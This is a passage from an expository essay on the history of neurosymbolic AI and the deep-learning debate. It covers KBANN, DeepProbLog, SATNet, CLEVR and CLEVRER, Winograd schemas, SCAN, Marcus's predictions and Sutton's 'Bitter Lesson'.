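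It is less clear that the logic itself helped. In *On the Informativeness of the DNA Promoter Sequences Domain Theory* (1995), Ortega dropped one poorly supported part of the promoter rules and let each remaining pattern match with up to two letters wrong. Without a network, these looser rules classified 99 of the 106 sequences correctly. Ortega chose the limit of two using all the sequences, so this is not a fair test of prediction. But when he let a program choose the limit from 85 training sequences, it still classified 92.5% of new ones correctly. Towell and Shavlik reported the same accuracy for KBANN on a slightly different split, with 80 training examples. The biologists' knowledge was valuable, but most of what training contributed on this problem may therefore have been to relax their rules from requiring all of the letters to requiring most of them.

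Training also made KBANN's rules unreadable. Towell and Shavlik listed this among its main limitations, since a trained network could not explain its decisions. In *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (1993), they presented a separate method for extracting rules from the trained network, and reported that these rules were comprehensible and nearly as accurate as the network. KBANN's input rules also had no variables. It could represent "position −36 is T", but not a rule that applied to any position, so it did not address the weakness Marcus and McCarthy had criticized.

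### Adding digits that a network has to read

*DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) kept the logic outside the network and sent gradients through the logic. It extends ProbLog, a programming language in which facts have probabilities and rules can have variables, so that a network can supply some of the probabilities.

Their main example uses MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. Each training example consists of two images and the sum of their digits, without labels for the individual digits. A person writes the rule for addition: the sum for two images is Z if the first shows a, the second shows b, and Z = a + b. The network has to learn what each digit looks like.

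Suppose the total is 8. For the first image, the network gives a probability of 0.8 to the digit 3 and 0.2 to 5. For the second, it gives 0.6 to 5 and 0.4 to 3. If all other digits have a negligible probability, the logic program finds two ways to reach 8:

P(8) = 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.48 + 0.08 = 0.56

The loss is −ln 0.56, or about 0.58, and falls to zero as P(8) approaches 1. To find the gradient, the program calculates how much P(8) would change with each probability. For "the first image is a 3" the answer is 0.6, the probability that the second image is a 5. For "the first image is a 5" it is 0.4, the probability that the second image is a 3.

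The network turns raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The gradient for each score is the network's probability for that digit minus the digit's probability once the total is known. The pair 3 and 5 accounts for 0.48 of the 0.56, or 86%. For the first image, the gradient for 3 is therefore 0.80 − 0.86 = −0.06, so training raises that score slightly. For the second image, the gradient for 5 is 0.60 − 0.86 = −0.26, so training raises that score more strongly. Ordinary backpropagation then adjusts the weights, and the logic program does not depend on the network's internal structure.

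The system can't work out from a total of 8 alone which image is the 3, but some totals identify both digits, since only two zeros make 0 and only two nines make 18. Over thousands of pairs, the arithmetic rule provides nearly the same information as labels on the digits would.

Manhaeve and colleagues compared this with an ordinary image network that had to choose directly among the 19 possible totals. DeepProbLog learned faster and scored higher. It also outperformed a better baseline that processed the two images separately with shared weights. After training on single digits, it could add three-digit numbers once a person had changed a few lines of the program. The ordinary network could not do this at all. But the DeepProbLog program contained the rule for addition, which neither baseline was given. The experiment therefore shows that a correct rule can replace a great deal of labeling,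 but not that a network couldn't have learned to add.

One misread digit also makes the sum wrong. Adding two three-digit numbers requires reading six digits, so at 99% accuracy per digit the system would get about 94% of such sums right. Manhaeve and colleagues found somewhat lower accuracy on the longer sums for this reason.

### Other ways to make logic differentiable

DeepProbLog belonged to a larger family of methods that replace true and false with numbers, so that training can change them gradually. Some of these methods add the logic to the training loss, as in semantic loss, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2018. For example, suppose the rule is that every square is a rectangle, and a network gives a tile a probability of 0.9 of being a square but only 0.3 of being a rectangle. If the two are independent, the chance that the tile breaks the rule is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, and the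 chance that it satisfies the rule is 0.37. Semantic loss then adds −ln 0.37 to the training loss. Raising "rectangle" or lowering "square" would reduce this penalty, and the gradient does both because the rule doesn't indicate which probability was wrong.

*A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems* (2024) contrasts semantic loss, which handles only statements without variables, with DeepProbLog, which can handle relations between objects. Manhaeve and colleagues describe several other related methods. Some use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true, to measure how far a network breaks a rule. Tim Rocktäschel and Sebastian Riedel rebuilt the proof procedure of the programming language Prolog so that gradients could pass through it. In "differentiable Forth", a person writes part of a program and networks fill in the gaps.

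Manhaeve and colleagues tested DeepProbLog on some tasks borrowed from differentiable Forth. In one, a person wrote a sorting procedure and left out only the decision whether to swap two neighboring numbers. Both systems learned to make that decision perfectly from lists of two or three numbers. When trained on lists of four, differentiable Forth sorted only 49% of eight-number lists correctly, while DeepProbLog still sorted all of them. On short arithmetic word problems, the two scored about the same, with 96% for differentiable Forth and 96–97% for DeepProbLog.

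### Why exact answers become expensive

In the digit example, the program could add up the probabilities of the different pairs because only one pair can be right. Most logic isn't so convenient. Manhaeve and colleagues describe a game in which the player wins with heads on either of two coins, or with a red ball from an urn. If the chances are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5, adding them gives 1.6, which is impossible. The mistake is to count several times the cases in which more than one of these things happens. The right answer is one minus the chance that all three fail:

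1 − 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.96

DeepProbLog avoids double counting in four steps. It first finds every rule and fact that the question depends on, running the network where it needs probabilities. It then writes a logical formula for when the answer is true. *On Scaling Neurosymbolic Programming through Guided Logical Inference* (2025) describes this formula as an "or" of many "ands", one for each combination of facts that makes the answer true. Next, DeepProbLog compiles the formula into a diagram whose branches don't overlap. Finally, it adds and multiplies probabilities from the bottom of the diagram to the top.

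The formula and the diagram can become too large. At most ten pairs of single digits give the same total. For two-digit numbers, a hundred pairs add up to 99, and each extra digit multiplies the maximum number of pairs by ten. With 15-digit numbers, there can be 10^15 pairs. A well-designed program can avoid this by adding column by column with a carry. But someone has to find such a shortcut for each problem, and computer scientists know of no method that is fast for every formula and doubt that one exists.

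Training makes the problem worse, because the system has to repeat this calculation many times while the network's predictions are still mostly guesses. On the sorting task, DeepProbLog needed 11 seconds to reach perfect accuracy with training lists of two numbers, and 245 seconds with lists of six. It was still faster than differentiable Forth, for which Manhaeve and colleagues give no times for lists longer than three. An ordinary network avoids this problem because its computation for each example has a fixed size, however many explanations the answer might have.

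### SATNet and the leaked labels

In DeepProbLog, people wrote the rules. *SATNet* (Wang, Donti and colleagues, 2019) was an attempt to have a network learn the rules, with people supplying only the solver that applies them. The solver handles a relaxed version of MAXSAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each variable so that as many conditions as possible hold.

For Sudoku, each cell needs nine variables, one for each possible digit, which makes 729 in total. SATNet represents each variable as an arrow of length 1. An arrow that points the same way as a reference arrow for "true" means true, the opposite direction means false, and directions in between express uncertainty. The solver keeps the arrows for the known cells fixed and turns the others, one at a time, toward the directions that best satisfy the conditions, which are represented by a table of learned numbers. Gradient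 training can adjust the table because small changes in it change the final directions smoothly.

Wang and colleagues trained SATNet on 9,000 puzzles with their solutions. It then solved 98.3% of new puzzles, while an image-style network solved 15.1%. When they scrambled the positions of the cells in the same way in every puzzle, SATNet did just as well and the image-style network solved none. This is good evidence that SATNet had learned the constraints without hints from the grid's layout. They also replaced the printed digits with handwritten ones, put an image network in front of SATNet and trained the two together. This version solved 63.2% of puzzles. Even with perfect logic, it would have solved only about 75%, because misreading one of the roughly 36 given digits is enough to spoil a puzzle.

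The visual result seemed to show that a system could learn both what digits look like and how Sudoku works from solved puzzles alone. *Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem* (Chang et al., 2020) showed that SATNet had, in effect, also been trained on labeled digits. The training loss compared all 81 output cells with the solution, including those already filled in. SATNet passes those cells through unchanged, so for each given digit the loss compared the image network's guess directly with the right answer. When Chang and colleagues removed this information, the system solved 0% of the puzzles.

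Their test did not undermine the result on printed digits. SATNet failed at symbol grounding, the step from images to symbols. It could learn rules about symbols it was given, but it could not learn the symbols and the rules at the same time. *Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet* (2021) reported a fix. The image network first learned to group digit images without labels, and SATNet could then solve the visual puzzles without the leak. The fix added learning to the neural part and left the logical part unchanged.

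### Questions about pictures

Visual question answering allowed a more direct comparison, since many groups tested very different systems on the same data. In 2017 Justin Johnson and colleagues released CLEVR, a set of computer-generated images of cubes, spheres and cylinders with questions such as how many metal things are to the left of the red cube. People answered 92.6% of the questions correctly, while the best network in the first tests reached 68.5%. Many researchers took this as a sign that ordinary networks could not reason in steps.

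The first answer was to build in the reasoning steps. A module network translates the question into a small program, such as "find the red cube, look left, keep the metal things, count", and assembles a network with one part for each instruction. Two such systems, one by Ronghang Hu and colleagues and the other by Johnson and colleagues, learned to write programs from examples supplied with the questions. In NS-VQA, a 2018 system from Kexin Yi and colleagues, networks list the objects in the picture and translate the question into a program, which hand-written code runs on the list.

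FiLM and MAC used no programs. In FiLM, by Ethan Perez and colleagues, an image network replaces each feature x it computes with γx + β, and another network calculates γ and β from the question. MAC, by Drew Hudson and Christopher Manning, repeats one learned step a dozen times. In each step it attends to some words of the question, then to some part of the image, and updates a memory. Hudson and Manning chose the step-by-step structure, but the network learned what to do in each step through training.

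| System | Training help beyond answers | Counting | Whether something exists | Comparing numbers | Naming a property | Comparing properties | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu's module network | Example programs | 68.5% | 85.7% | 84.9% | 90.0% | 88.7% | 83.7% |
| Johnson's module network | 700,000 programs | 92.7% | 97.1% | 98.7% | 98.1% | 98.9% | 96.9% |
| FiLM | None | 94.3% | 99.1% | 96.8% | 99.1% | 99.1% | 97.7% |
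| MAC | None | 97.1% | 99.5% | 99.1% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 98.9% |
| NS-VQA | 270 programs; labeled objects in 4,000 images | 99.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

NS-VQA has the best score in every column and needed very few example programs. Still, the prediction that networks would need explicit programs for such questions had failed within about a year of CLEVR's release. One reason to discount the last point or so of accuracy is that Johnson and colleagues had generated CLEVR's questions from programs with a fixed list of operations, and NS-VQA's hand-written code carried out the same kinds of operations. Nobody has such a list for the questions people ask about photographs.

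CLEVRER, which Yi and colleagues released in 2020, was a harder test of the same kind. It has 20,000 short videos of objects colliding, with questions about what happened, what caused it, what will happen next, and what would have happened if one object had been missing. Their system, NS-DR, combined a hand-written program executor with three networks that recognized objects, predicted motion, and translated questions into programs. It learned from labeled objects and example programs. The best purely neural system in their comparison, a version of MAC with added information about objects, did badly on everything except questions about what happened. These results looked like strong support for the neurosymbolic side.

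In December 2020 David Ding and colleagues at DeepMind released a system based on attention, the mechanism language models use to weigh different parts of their input. They published it at a conference the next year. One network learned, without labels, to divide each video frame into objects. A second processed these objects together with the words of the question, and was also trained to fill in objects that the researchers had hidden from it. The system had no program executor, example programs or object labels. The scores below count a multiple-choice question as correct only if the system judged every option correctly.

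| Question type | MAC with object information | NS-DR | Ding and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 86.4% | 88.1% | 94.0% |
| What caused it | 22.3% | 79.6% | 96.0% |
| What happens next | 42.9% | 68.7% | 87.5% |
| What if an object were missing | 25.1% | 42.2% | 75.6% |

The learned system's lead was largest on the questions that depend most on reasoning. Ding and colleagues also reported that it beat the earlier neurosymbolic systems with less than 60% of the labeled data, which weakens the usual argument that built-in logic reduces the amount of data a system needs. Earlier work had used these videos to argue for neurosymbolic methods, and Ding and colleagues concluded that their results refuted that argument.

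That goes a little too far, because their network still relied on a human design choice, the division into objects, and performed worse without it. Later in 2021 another group's system, with a built-in physics simulator, overtook it on questions about the future and about missing objects. But a division into objects builds in much less than a list of logical operations does. The comparison with NS-DR also suggests that NS-DR lost points because of its motion predictions. Its executor made no mistakes of its own, but it could reason only about the motions that a learned network had predicted.

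### Networks trained to do formal deduction

*Deep Deductive Reasoning is a Hard Deep Learning Problem*, by Hitzler, Rayan and colleagues, reports that networks do not learn formal deduction easily. This may be surprising if a network can learn to answer questions about collisions, since deduction has exact rules and a conventional program can generate unlimited correct examples.

In one of their experiments, networks had to draw conclusions in a simple logic for describing categories, such as "every A is a B". They used LSTMs, which read a sequence one item at a time. They replaced all names with random numbers so that the networks could rely only on the structure of the statements. In one version, they also trained the network on the statements a conventional reasoner had used at each step. The results were only a little better than guessing.

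In another experiment, Hitzler and colleagues used about 16,000 collections of subject-relation-object facts. Fifteen fixed rules are enough to derive everything that follows from such a collection. They trained a pointer network, which builds its output by selecting items from its input, to derive these facts. It got fewer than 10% of them right. An earlier preprint on the same method had reported good results, but they found that its evaluation had scored single tokens instead of whole facts, and that the filler added to make all inputs equally long seemed to have inflated the score.

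Other groups did better on parts of the problem. Hitzler and colleagues list systems with accuracies of 95% to nearly 100%, but most of these work only with the names they saw in training, which is the old problem of variables in a form that is easy to measure. One network could handle new names, with an accuracy of 52–96%, but it could only judge proposed conclusions, not produce them. No system in their survey could both handle new names and produce conclusions.

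Hitzler and colleagues also ask whether the failures were inevitable. For the hardest logics, no network of manageable size can always be right. If a widely believed conjecture is correct, the same is true for the simpler problem of deciding whether a set of true-or-false conditions can all hold. But these limits apply to any method that has to answer quickly, and conventional solvers avoid them only by taking very long on hard cases. Nor can the limits explain a failure on the simple logics in the experiments, which conventional methods can handle quickly. Hitzler and colleagues conclude that theory has not yet shown any aspect of reasoning to be especially hard for networks. Their negative results are sound evidence about the rather small networks they trained from scratch, but much weaker evidence about networks in general.

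### Why these methods remained a specialty

Saker and colleagues searched five leading conferences and found one neurosymbolic paper from 2011 to 2015 and 15 from 2020. Interest was clearly growing, but these papers were still a small share of the total, since one of the five conferences alone accepted 1,900 papers that year.

The need for hand-made symbols probably limited these methods most. Someone had to decide that the relevant facts were digits, or DNA letters at numbered positions, or a short list of shapes and colors. This is reasonable for Sudoku but close to impossible for ordinary text or photographs, where much of the difficulty is working out which facts are relevant. The computation needed for exact inference was a second obstacle, and it grew just as ordinary networks were improving by training on more data. On the shared tests where built-in logic had seemed most necessary,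 learned systems caught up within a year or two. A researcher in 2021 could reasonably prefer ordinary networks because they didn't need to be redesigned for the next task.

Advocates of explicit logic can still point to how little training data it can require. Marianne Defresne's *Bridging the gap between learning and reasoning* (AIhub, 2023) describes a system in which a network learns the rules of Sudoku and a separate solver applies them. It needed 200 solved grids, compared with 9,000 for earlier hybrid systems and 180,000 for a purely neural one. Defresne reports that it trained in 15 minutes and never failed to solve a grid, while the others sometimes failed on the hardest ones. The first training method learned only the rule for rows, because the other digits in a row were enough to determine a single missing one. The team had to hide more cells before the network learned the rules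 for columns and squares. They then used the approach to design proteins, which also involves filling positions under constraints.

The other lasting advantage is that a person can check part of the system. Of the 43 papers that Saker and colleagues examined, 25 aimed to make systems easier to interpret, while only 7 dealt with learning from little data and 8 with unfamiliar conditions. In Defresne's system, a person can inspect the learned rules and see why the solver filled a cell the way it did. If the rules are right, the solver's answer is right too, which a test score can't guarantee. For someone designing a safety check or verifying a circuit, that guarantee may matter more than a few points of accuracy, whether or not networks ever needed logic to become more capable.

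## Predictions during the rise of deep learning and the tests they named, 2012–2022

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won a major image-recognition contest with a deep network, and within a few years deep learning dominated AI research. Anyone who still thought that networks needed explicit logic had to explain what deep learning would fail to do without it. Some critics named a test, and most of those tests now have a result. Others named only an ability they thought networks lacked, which makes their predictions harder to judge.

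### Pronouns as a test of common sense

Readers can easily tell that "it" means the trophy in "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big". If "small" replaces "big", "it" refers to the suitcase. In 2012 Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, in *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, proposed using such pairs in place of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. A program would get one sentence from each pair, picked at random, and say what the pronoun refers to. Guessing scores 50% on average, and so does any method that ignores the changed word, such as always choosing the nearest noun, because such a method gets exactly one sentence in each pair right.

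The three researchers also tried to exclude pairs that word associations could solve. They rejected a sentence in which a racecar passes a school bus because "it" was going so "fast" or "slow", since "racecar" and "fast" often occur together. They wrote that having people record everyday knowledge in a formal language for a program to reason with "remains the most likely path to success". But they did not require this approach, and they accepted that statistics over large amounts of text might work better ("so be it"), which made it clearer what would prove their prediction wrong than it was for most predictions in this dispute.

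*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) recounts the challenge's only contest, in 2016, where six programs attempted 60 pronoun problems. Most relied on hand-written knowledge and did no better than chance, because their designers had supplied only the facts that the published examples required. A neural system came first with 58%, which was too low for a prize or a second round, according to New York University's *The Winograd Schema Challenge* page. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) dates the first above-chance score on the original sentences to 2018, at 57.1%. By May 2019 a language model had reached 72.5%, and in November another, RoBERTa, reached 90.1%, against about 95% for people. RoBERTa had learned from ordinary text and then from some 40,000 pronoun sentences by crowd workers, without hand-written rules about the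 objects in the problems.

There is a serious worry that the model that scored 90.1% had already seen the answers. Levesque and colleagues had assumed that the answers would not be on the web, but they had put their own collection there. Copied answers can't explain another result from 2019, when a language model scored 89.0% on a version of the test whose sentences came from an unreleased collection.

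Another weakness was that word associations were enough to solve 37 of the 273 sentences in the standard set. Yanai Elazar and colleagues also objected to scoring each sentence separately, since a model that answers "the trophy" for both sentences in a pair gets one right without understanding either. When they corrected for this and for other flaws in the tests and training, scores dropped considerably. Kocijan and colleagues accept much of this criticism but note that it concerns models trained specifically for the task, not later models without that training.

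Davis, Morgenstern and Marcus, all long-standing advocates of explicit knowledge, wrote this review with two others. They concede that they were wrong to assume that resolving pronouns requires common sense. They also maintain that the models still lacked common sense, and recall that Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in 2011 that engineers would find "clever tricks" for this one task. Both points can be true. The prediction about which method would pass the test failed, and so did the assumption that passing it would demonstrate common sense.

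### School science exams

The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle chose a less artificial test, the science exams that New York State gives to schoolchildren. In 2016 Peter Clark and colleagues described an early version of Aristo, the institute's program, which combined five solvers. Some looked for matching text or for words that often occur together. One applied rules that a program had extracted from text, and another searched tables for the chain of facts that best connected the question to an answer. Together the solvers scored 71.3% on fourth-grade multiple-choice questions without diagrams. In a public contest with eighth-grade questions, the best of several hundred teams scored 59.3%.

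In 2019 Aristo, still a mixture but now of eight solvers, scored 91.6% on the eighth-grade exam and 83.5% on the twelfth-grade one. According to the institute's separate scores for each solver, the one built on RoBERTa reached about 88% on the eighth-grade exam by itself, while the older solvers scored in the 60s. An advocate of hybrid systems could claim the combined result as a success, but the other seven solvers added roughly three points. The test left out the exams' questions with diagrams and those that required a written answer.

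### What Marcus and Bengio thought was missing

Marcus made the best-known predictions of the period, but he rarely tied them to a specific test. In *Is “Deep Learning” a Revolution in Artificial Intelligence?*, published in the New Yorker in November 2012, he wrote that deep learning lacked ways to represent causes, would probably struggle with ideas such as "sibling", and had "no obvious ways of performing logical inferences". He held up IBM's quiz-show champion Watson as a model because it combined many techniques, including deduction. His criticism fairly described the networks of 2012, but he set no deadline for his forecast.

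In January 2018 Marcus listed ten concerns in *Deep Learning* and suggested that other techniques must supplement deep learning if AI is to become general. He recommended harder challenges to researchers, including the Allen Institute's eighth-grade science test, which Aristo passed the next year. That December, in his Nautilus essay *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols*, he wrote that deep learning had "no obvious way of incorporating basic facts like 'dogs have noses'", whereas symbols could in principle take in all the knowledge in Wikipedia and textbooks. Within a year Fabio Petroni and colleagues found that BERT, a language model from 2018, could fill in the blanks in many factual sentences without any extra training. It had picked up the facts while learning to predict missing words. Language models do take in facts from text, but they also state falsehoods, so they are not dependable stores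 of facts.

Yoshua Bengio, one of deep learning's pioneers, agreed with part of the criticism. In a 2018 interview that Marcus quotes with approval, he said he wanted to extend deep learning to reasoning and causality. He developed the idea in a talk at NeurIPS in December 2019, using the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between System 1, which is fast and automatic, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. Bengio thought that networks had mastered System 1 and now needed System 2, including the ability to handle variables and recombine pieces of knowledge in new situations. But he rejected classical symbolic AI for this because it learned poorly, handled uncertainty badly and used symbols that had no connection to perception.

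The two men debated in Montreal later that month. D'Avila Garcez and Lamb report that Marcus sympathized with Bengio's proposals but worried that they would "not suffice on their own". Both men thought that the networks of 2019 lacked deliberate reasoning, so their disagreement was about whether training could produce it. Kahneman remarked on a panel with Bengio, Hinton and Yann LeCun in early 2020 that System 2 does involve manipulating symbols. That supports Marcus's account of the mind, but a network could also learn to manipulate symbols.

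### New combinations of familiar words

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni built a test of exactly this ability in 2018. Their SCAN data set has about 20,000 commands in a tiny artificial language, each with the actions that carry it out. One possible command is "jump twice after walk left". "Walk left" means turning left and then walking, "jump twice" means two jumps, and "after" reverses the order in which the parts appear. The correct output is therefore

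LTURN WALK JUMP JUMP

where LTURN is a left turn. Anyone who knows the words and the way they combine can carry out a command they have never heard.

Lake and Baroni trained networks that read a command one word at a time and then wrote the actions one by one. When they split the commands randomly into training and test sets, the best network got 99.8% right. In a harder split, training included "jump" only as a command by itself, along with all the commands for the other verbs. The best network got just over 1% of the longer "jump" commands right. In another, the test commands required longer action sequences than any in training, and the best score was about 21%.

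The "jump" result has the same kind of cause as the failure to copy odd numbers. Training never rewarded the network for producing JUMP as part of a longer sequence. When the researchers held out "turn left" in the same way, the network got about 90% right, because it had practiced the left-turn action in commands such as "walk left". The "jump" result was a sound finding about standard networks with standard training, and it confirmed Marcus's earlier warning about features that never vary in the examples.

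One of the first complete solutions to SCAN used hand-written structure, so on this test the advocates of hybrids were right for a time. In 2020 Xinyun Chen and colleagues attached a network to a symbolic stack machine, a simple device that stores partial results and combines them. The network learned which operations to use, and the system scored 100% on SCAN, including the longer sequences.

In 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues got similar scores from a general language model, OpenAI's code-davinci-002, without changing the network. They showed it 14 worked examples of how to split a command into shorter ones and translate them in order of difficulty. The model then solved at least 99% of the commands, even on the length test. With ordinary examples of written-out reasoning it solved only 16%, which suggests that it had not memorized SCAN's answers from the web. Zhou and colleagues did contribute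 some structure by working out how to split the commands and having the model write repetitions in a shorthand like "JUMP" * 2, which a short script expanded.

Lake and Baroni returned to the problem in 2023 with a different way of training. They trained a standard transformer, the type of network behind language models, on a long series of small puzzles. Each puzzle gave some words new meanings, showed a few examples and asked for new combinations. Because the meanings changed from one puzzle to the next, the network could carry over only how to combine words. This network got more than 99% of the "jump" commands right. In a separate test with invented words, its answers resembled those of human volunteers, including some of their characteristic mistakes.

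The network still got every command wrong on the length test. The two original critics had therefore shown that a network with no built-in rules can learn one kind of systematicity without learning the others. In their 2026 article, Belle and Marcus cite only the 2018 paper, as evidence that networks struggle with composite reasoning. That is a fair account of the 2018 networks, but it omits the later network's success.

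### Walls and bets in 2022

Marcus's most famous prediction is the title of his essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), also in Nautilus. He argued that deep learning might already be reaching diminishing returns, because larger models had stopped improving much on some measures of truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. In one of his examples, GPT-3, then OpenAI's best-known language model, continued a story about a thirsty person who adds a teaspoon of grape juice to cranberry juice. In GPT-3's continuation, the person drinks the mixture and dies.

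The essay also cited a 2021 competition in NetHack, where the best symbolic program, which used hand-written rules, beat the best deep learning entry by about three to one. NetHack is a computer game from 1987 in which the player explores a dungeon that is different each time, so memorizing a map doesn't help. The symbolic advantage lasted longer than most. In BALROG, a set of game tests from late 2024, the best language model got less than 2% of the way through NetHack by the test's measure of progress. The symbolic program did not finish the game either, but it is a good example of human knowledge beating learning on a task that takes many thousands of steps.

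The broader forecast did badly. In April 2022, a month after the essay, Google described PaLM, a larger language model that improved sharply on many reasoning tests. Marcus had a better case on trustworthiness, which he had also written about. In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, he wrote that he would raise the same concerns again. A model can get much better at reasoning and still invent facts, so better test results don't show that it is trustworthy.

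Such doubts were ordinary enough to appear in teaching materials that year. The University of Rochester lecture notes *Neural-Network-Based Reasoning* (21 November 2022) described multi-step reasoning and natural dialogue as still largely beyond deep networks, and the only "truly competent" dialogue and reasoning systems as symbolic. Nine days later OpenAI released ChatGPT, a dialogue system with no symbolic representation of meaning, which made the claim about dialogue obsolete. The claim about reasoning lasted longer, since the first ChatGPT often made mistakes in logic and arithmetic. The notes' evidence included a system that used a network only to translate questions into database queries and found the answers by following links between facts. With half of the facts missing, it got 70% right, compared with 30–48% for earlier methods.

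An exchange on an online forum that year shows how quickly an example could become outdated and why the critics were still not convinced. One critic wrote that no language model he had found could reliably identify what "it" meant in "The dog chased the cat but it got away" and in the same sentence ending "but it tripped and fell". A reader tried each sentence five times on GPT-3 and reported that all ten answers were correct. The critic then asked whether "the moon is made of green cheese, and cows chew cud" implies that the moon is made of green cheese. It does, regardless of what the moon is actually made of, but GPT-3 kept answering that the moon is not made of cheese. Even when the reader asked it to explain step by step, it was right less than half the time.

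The blogger Scott Alexander made a bet with a reader called Vitor over a similar argument. Image generators in June 2022 could draw a raven, a key and a woman, but tended to mix up which object belonged where. Some critics thought this showed a basic inability to represent structure. Alexander bet that a model would overcome the problem by June 2025. He wrote five prompts, including one for a stained-glass picture of a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's beak. A model would get ten tries at each prompt, and Alexander would win if it got every detail right at least once for three of the five.

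Alexander declared victory after three months, using pictures from Google's Imagen. He withdrew the claim after readers objected that some details were wrong and that he had replaced the people with robots, because Imagen's operators did not allow human figures. In 2025 the image generator in OpenAI's GPT-4o met the terms before the deadline, and he and Vitor agreed that he had won. OpenAI has not published the full design, but it describes the generator as a network that learned from images and text, and nothing suggests that it uses a hand-written grammar of scenes. Five prompts are a small sample, and a model that can place one raven may still fail with ten objects, but the bet showed that models could compose such scenes without a new kind of machinery.

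### Shortcuts and long multiplication

A network can pass a test of logic without having learned the logic. Honghua Zhang and colleagues at UCLA demonstrated this in 2022 with problems that consist of facts, rules and a question. For example, given the facts "rainy" and "cold" and the rules "if rainy and cold, then dark" and "if dark, then quiet", the question is whether "quiet" follows. The researchers first proved that BERT can represent a correct method by working out weights that would solve every problem up to a certain size. They then trained BERT on examples in the usual way, and it answered almost all the problems correctly.

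BERT had not learned the correct method. When a different program generated the problems, using the same rules of logic, BERT's accuracy fell, and on problems with the longest chains of reasoning it did little better than guessing. One reason was that problems with more rules more often have the answer "yes", because more rules allow more conclusions. Counting rules is easier to learn than following them, and it works well as long as the training and test problems come from the same source. Zhang and colleagues removed this clue from the training data, but BERT still failed to generalize fully. Many other statistical clues remained, and the researchers saw no practical way to remove them all at once.

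This result is among the best evidence for the critics from the period. It shows that a high score on new problems may not indicate reasoning if the problems resemble the training examples. In this one case, people could write the logic into the network's weights but training could not find it, so a network may fail to learn a solution it can represent. However, BERT had to produce its answer in a single pass, without writing out intermediate steps, and it was a small model even by 2022 standards.

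In 2023 Nouha Dziri and colleagues found a similar pattern in much larger models. GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right, but only 4% of four-digit ones. Small errors compound over the many steps of a multiplication, as they did when DeepProbLog had to read six digits for one sum. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n steps all succeed is

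P(correct) = pⁿ

If each step independently has a 99% chance of being right, a 20-step calculation comes out right 82% of the time and a 100-step calculation 37% of the time. Dziri and colleagues proved a more careful version of this and argued that such errors must make models fail on long enough problems.

GPT-4's scores fell more than accumulating errors alone would explain. Multiplying two three-digit numbers takes 9 products of single digits, and multiplying two four-digit numbers takes 16. If the error rate per product had stayed the same, GPT-4's score of 59% on the first would imply about 39% on the second, but it scored 4%. So each step was probably also less reliable in the longer problems, as one would expect if the model was partly matching patterns from training. Dziri and colleagues found other signs of this. Models often got the last digit right when the rest was wrong, and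 the last digit can be found without doing the whole calculation. For 347 × 286, it depends only on 7 × 6 = 42, so it must be 2. After they trained GPT-3 on many shorter multiplications, it was nearly perfect at those but still failed at longer ones.

The formula does not set a permanent limit. At p = 0.9999 a calculation of 100 steps succeeds 99% of the time, and a model that checks its work can catch errors, which the formula does not account for. In 2024 Yuntian Deng and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small, a tiny language model by that year's standards, on multiplications with the working written out, then removed the written steps a few at a time. The final model multiplied nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy without writing any working, whereas ordinary training had failed beyond four digits. A conventional program generated the worked examples, so hand-coded arithmetic shaped the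 training data, but the final model contained none. A calculator needs no training and works for any length its memory allows. The critics' general point still holds, because training a model on one length does not guarantee accuracy on greater lengths.

### The Bitter Lesson

In his short essay "The Bitter Lesson" (March 2019), Richard Sutton offered a general reason why predictions in favor of hand-written knowledge fail. He argued that building researchers' knowledge into a system helps at first, but later the system stops improving. Meanwhile computers keep getting cheaper, and eventually a simpler method that can use more computation overtakes it. Sutton's examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, where experts had spent years encoding human knowledge that turned out not to matter much.

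Sutton named learning and search as two methods that keep benefiting from more computation. Search, which means trying out many possible sequences of moves or steps, is one of the oldest techniques of symbolic AI. Marcus counts AlphaGo as a hybrid in his 2022 Nautilus essay because it uses search. The Bitter Lesson therefore argues against building in knowledge of a particular subject, not against symbols as such. Someone could accept all of it and still expect the best systems to include a general-purpose solver.

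The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week in a post, "A Better Lesson". He pointed out that people still contributed knowledge to deep learning, but now did so through the design of the network. For instance, the networks that succeeded in vision apply the same weights at every position in an image, because their designers knew that a cat is still a cat wherever it appears. He also objected that learning systems need far more examples and energy than people do, and that computers could not keep getting cheaper at the old pace.

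Brooks was right that human design did not disappear. On SCAN, for example, both Zhou's worked examples and Lake and Baroni's training puzzles depended on people who had thought hard about what it means to combine words. But sharing weights across an image is a much weaker form of knowledge than a rule for recognizing cats, and Sutton's argument is mostly about rules of that kind. His argument held up well on Winograd sentences and science exams, where general language models replaced hand-written facts within about three years. NetHack is the main exception, though Sutton set no deadline, so a defender can always say that learning will win there eventually.

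### Which predictions count

Selective quotation can make either side look foolish. In 2016 Hinton told a conference that people should stop training radiologists because it was obvious that deep learning would do better within five years. Marcus observed in 2022 that no radiologist had lost their job to it. Also in 2016, Andrew Ng suggested that AI could now or soon do any mental task that takes a person less than a second. A record of failed forecasts should include these, though they concern the speed of progress and not the need for logic.

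The selection of tests can also make deep learning's critics look worse than they deserve. A critic who names a clear test gives engineers a target, and the tests people remember are often the ones that deep learning later passed. Complaints about reliability or understanding can't be settled by a single test, so lists of failed predictions rarely include them, and readers of those lists can miss the complaints that are still correct. The last column of the table below is therefore more informative about the dispute than the number of wins.

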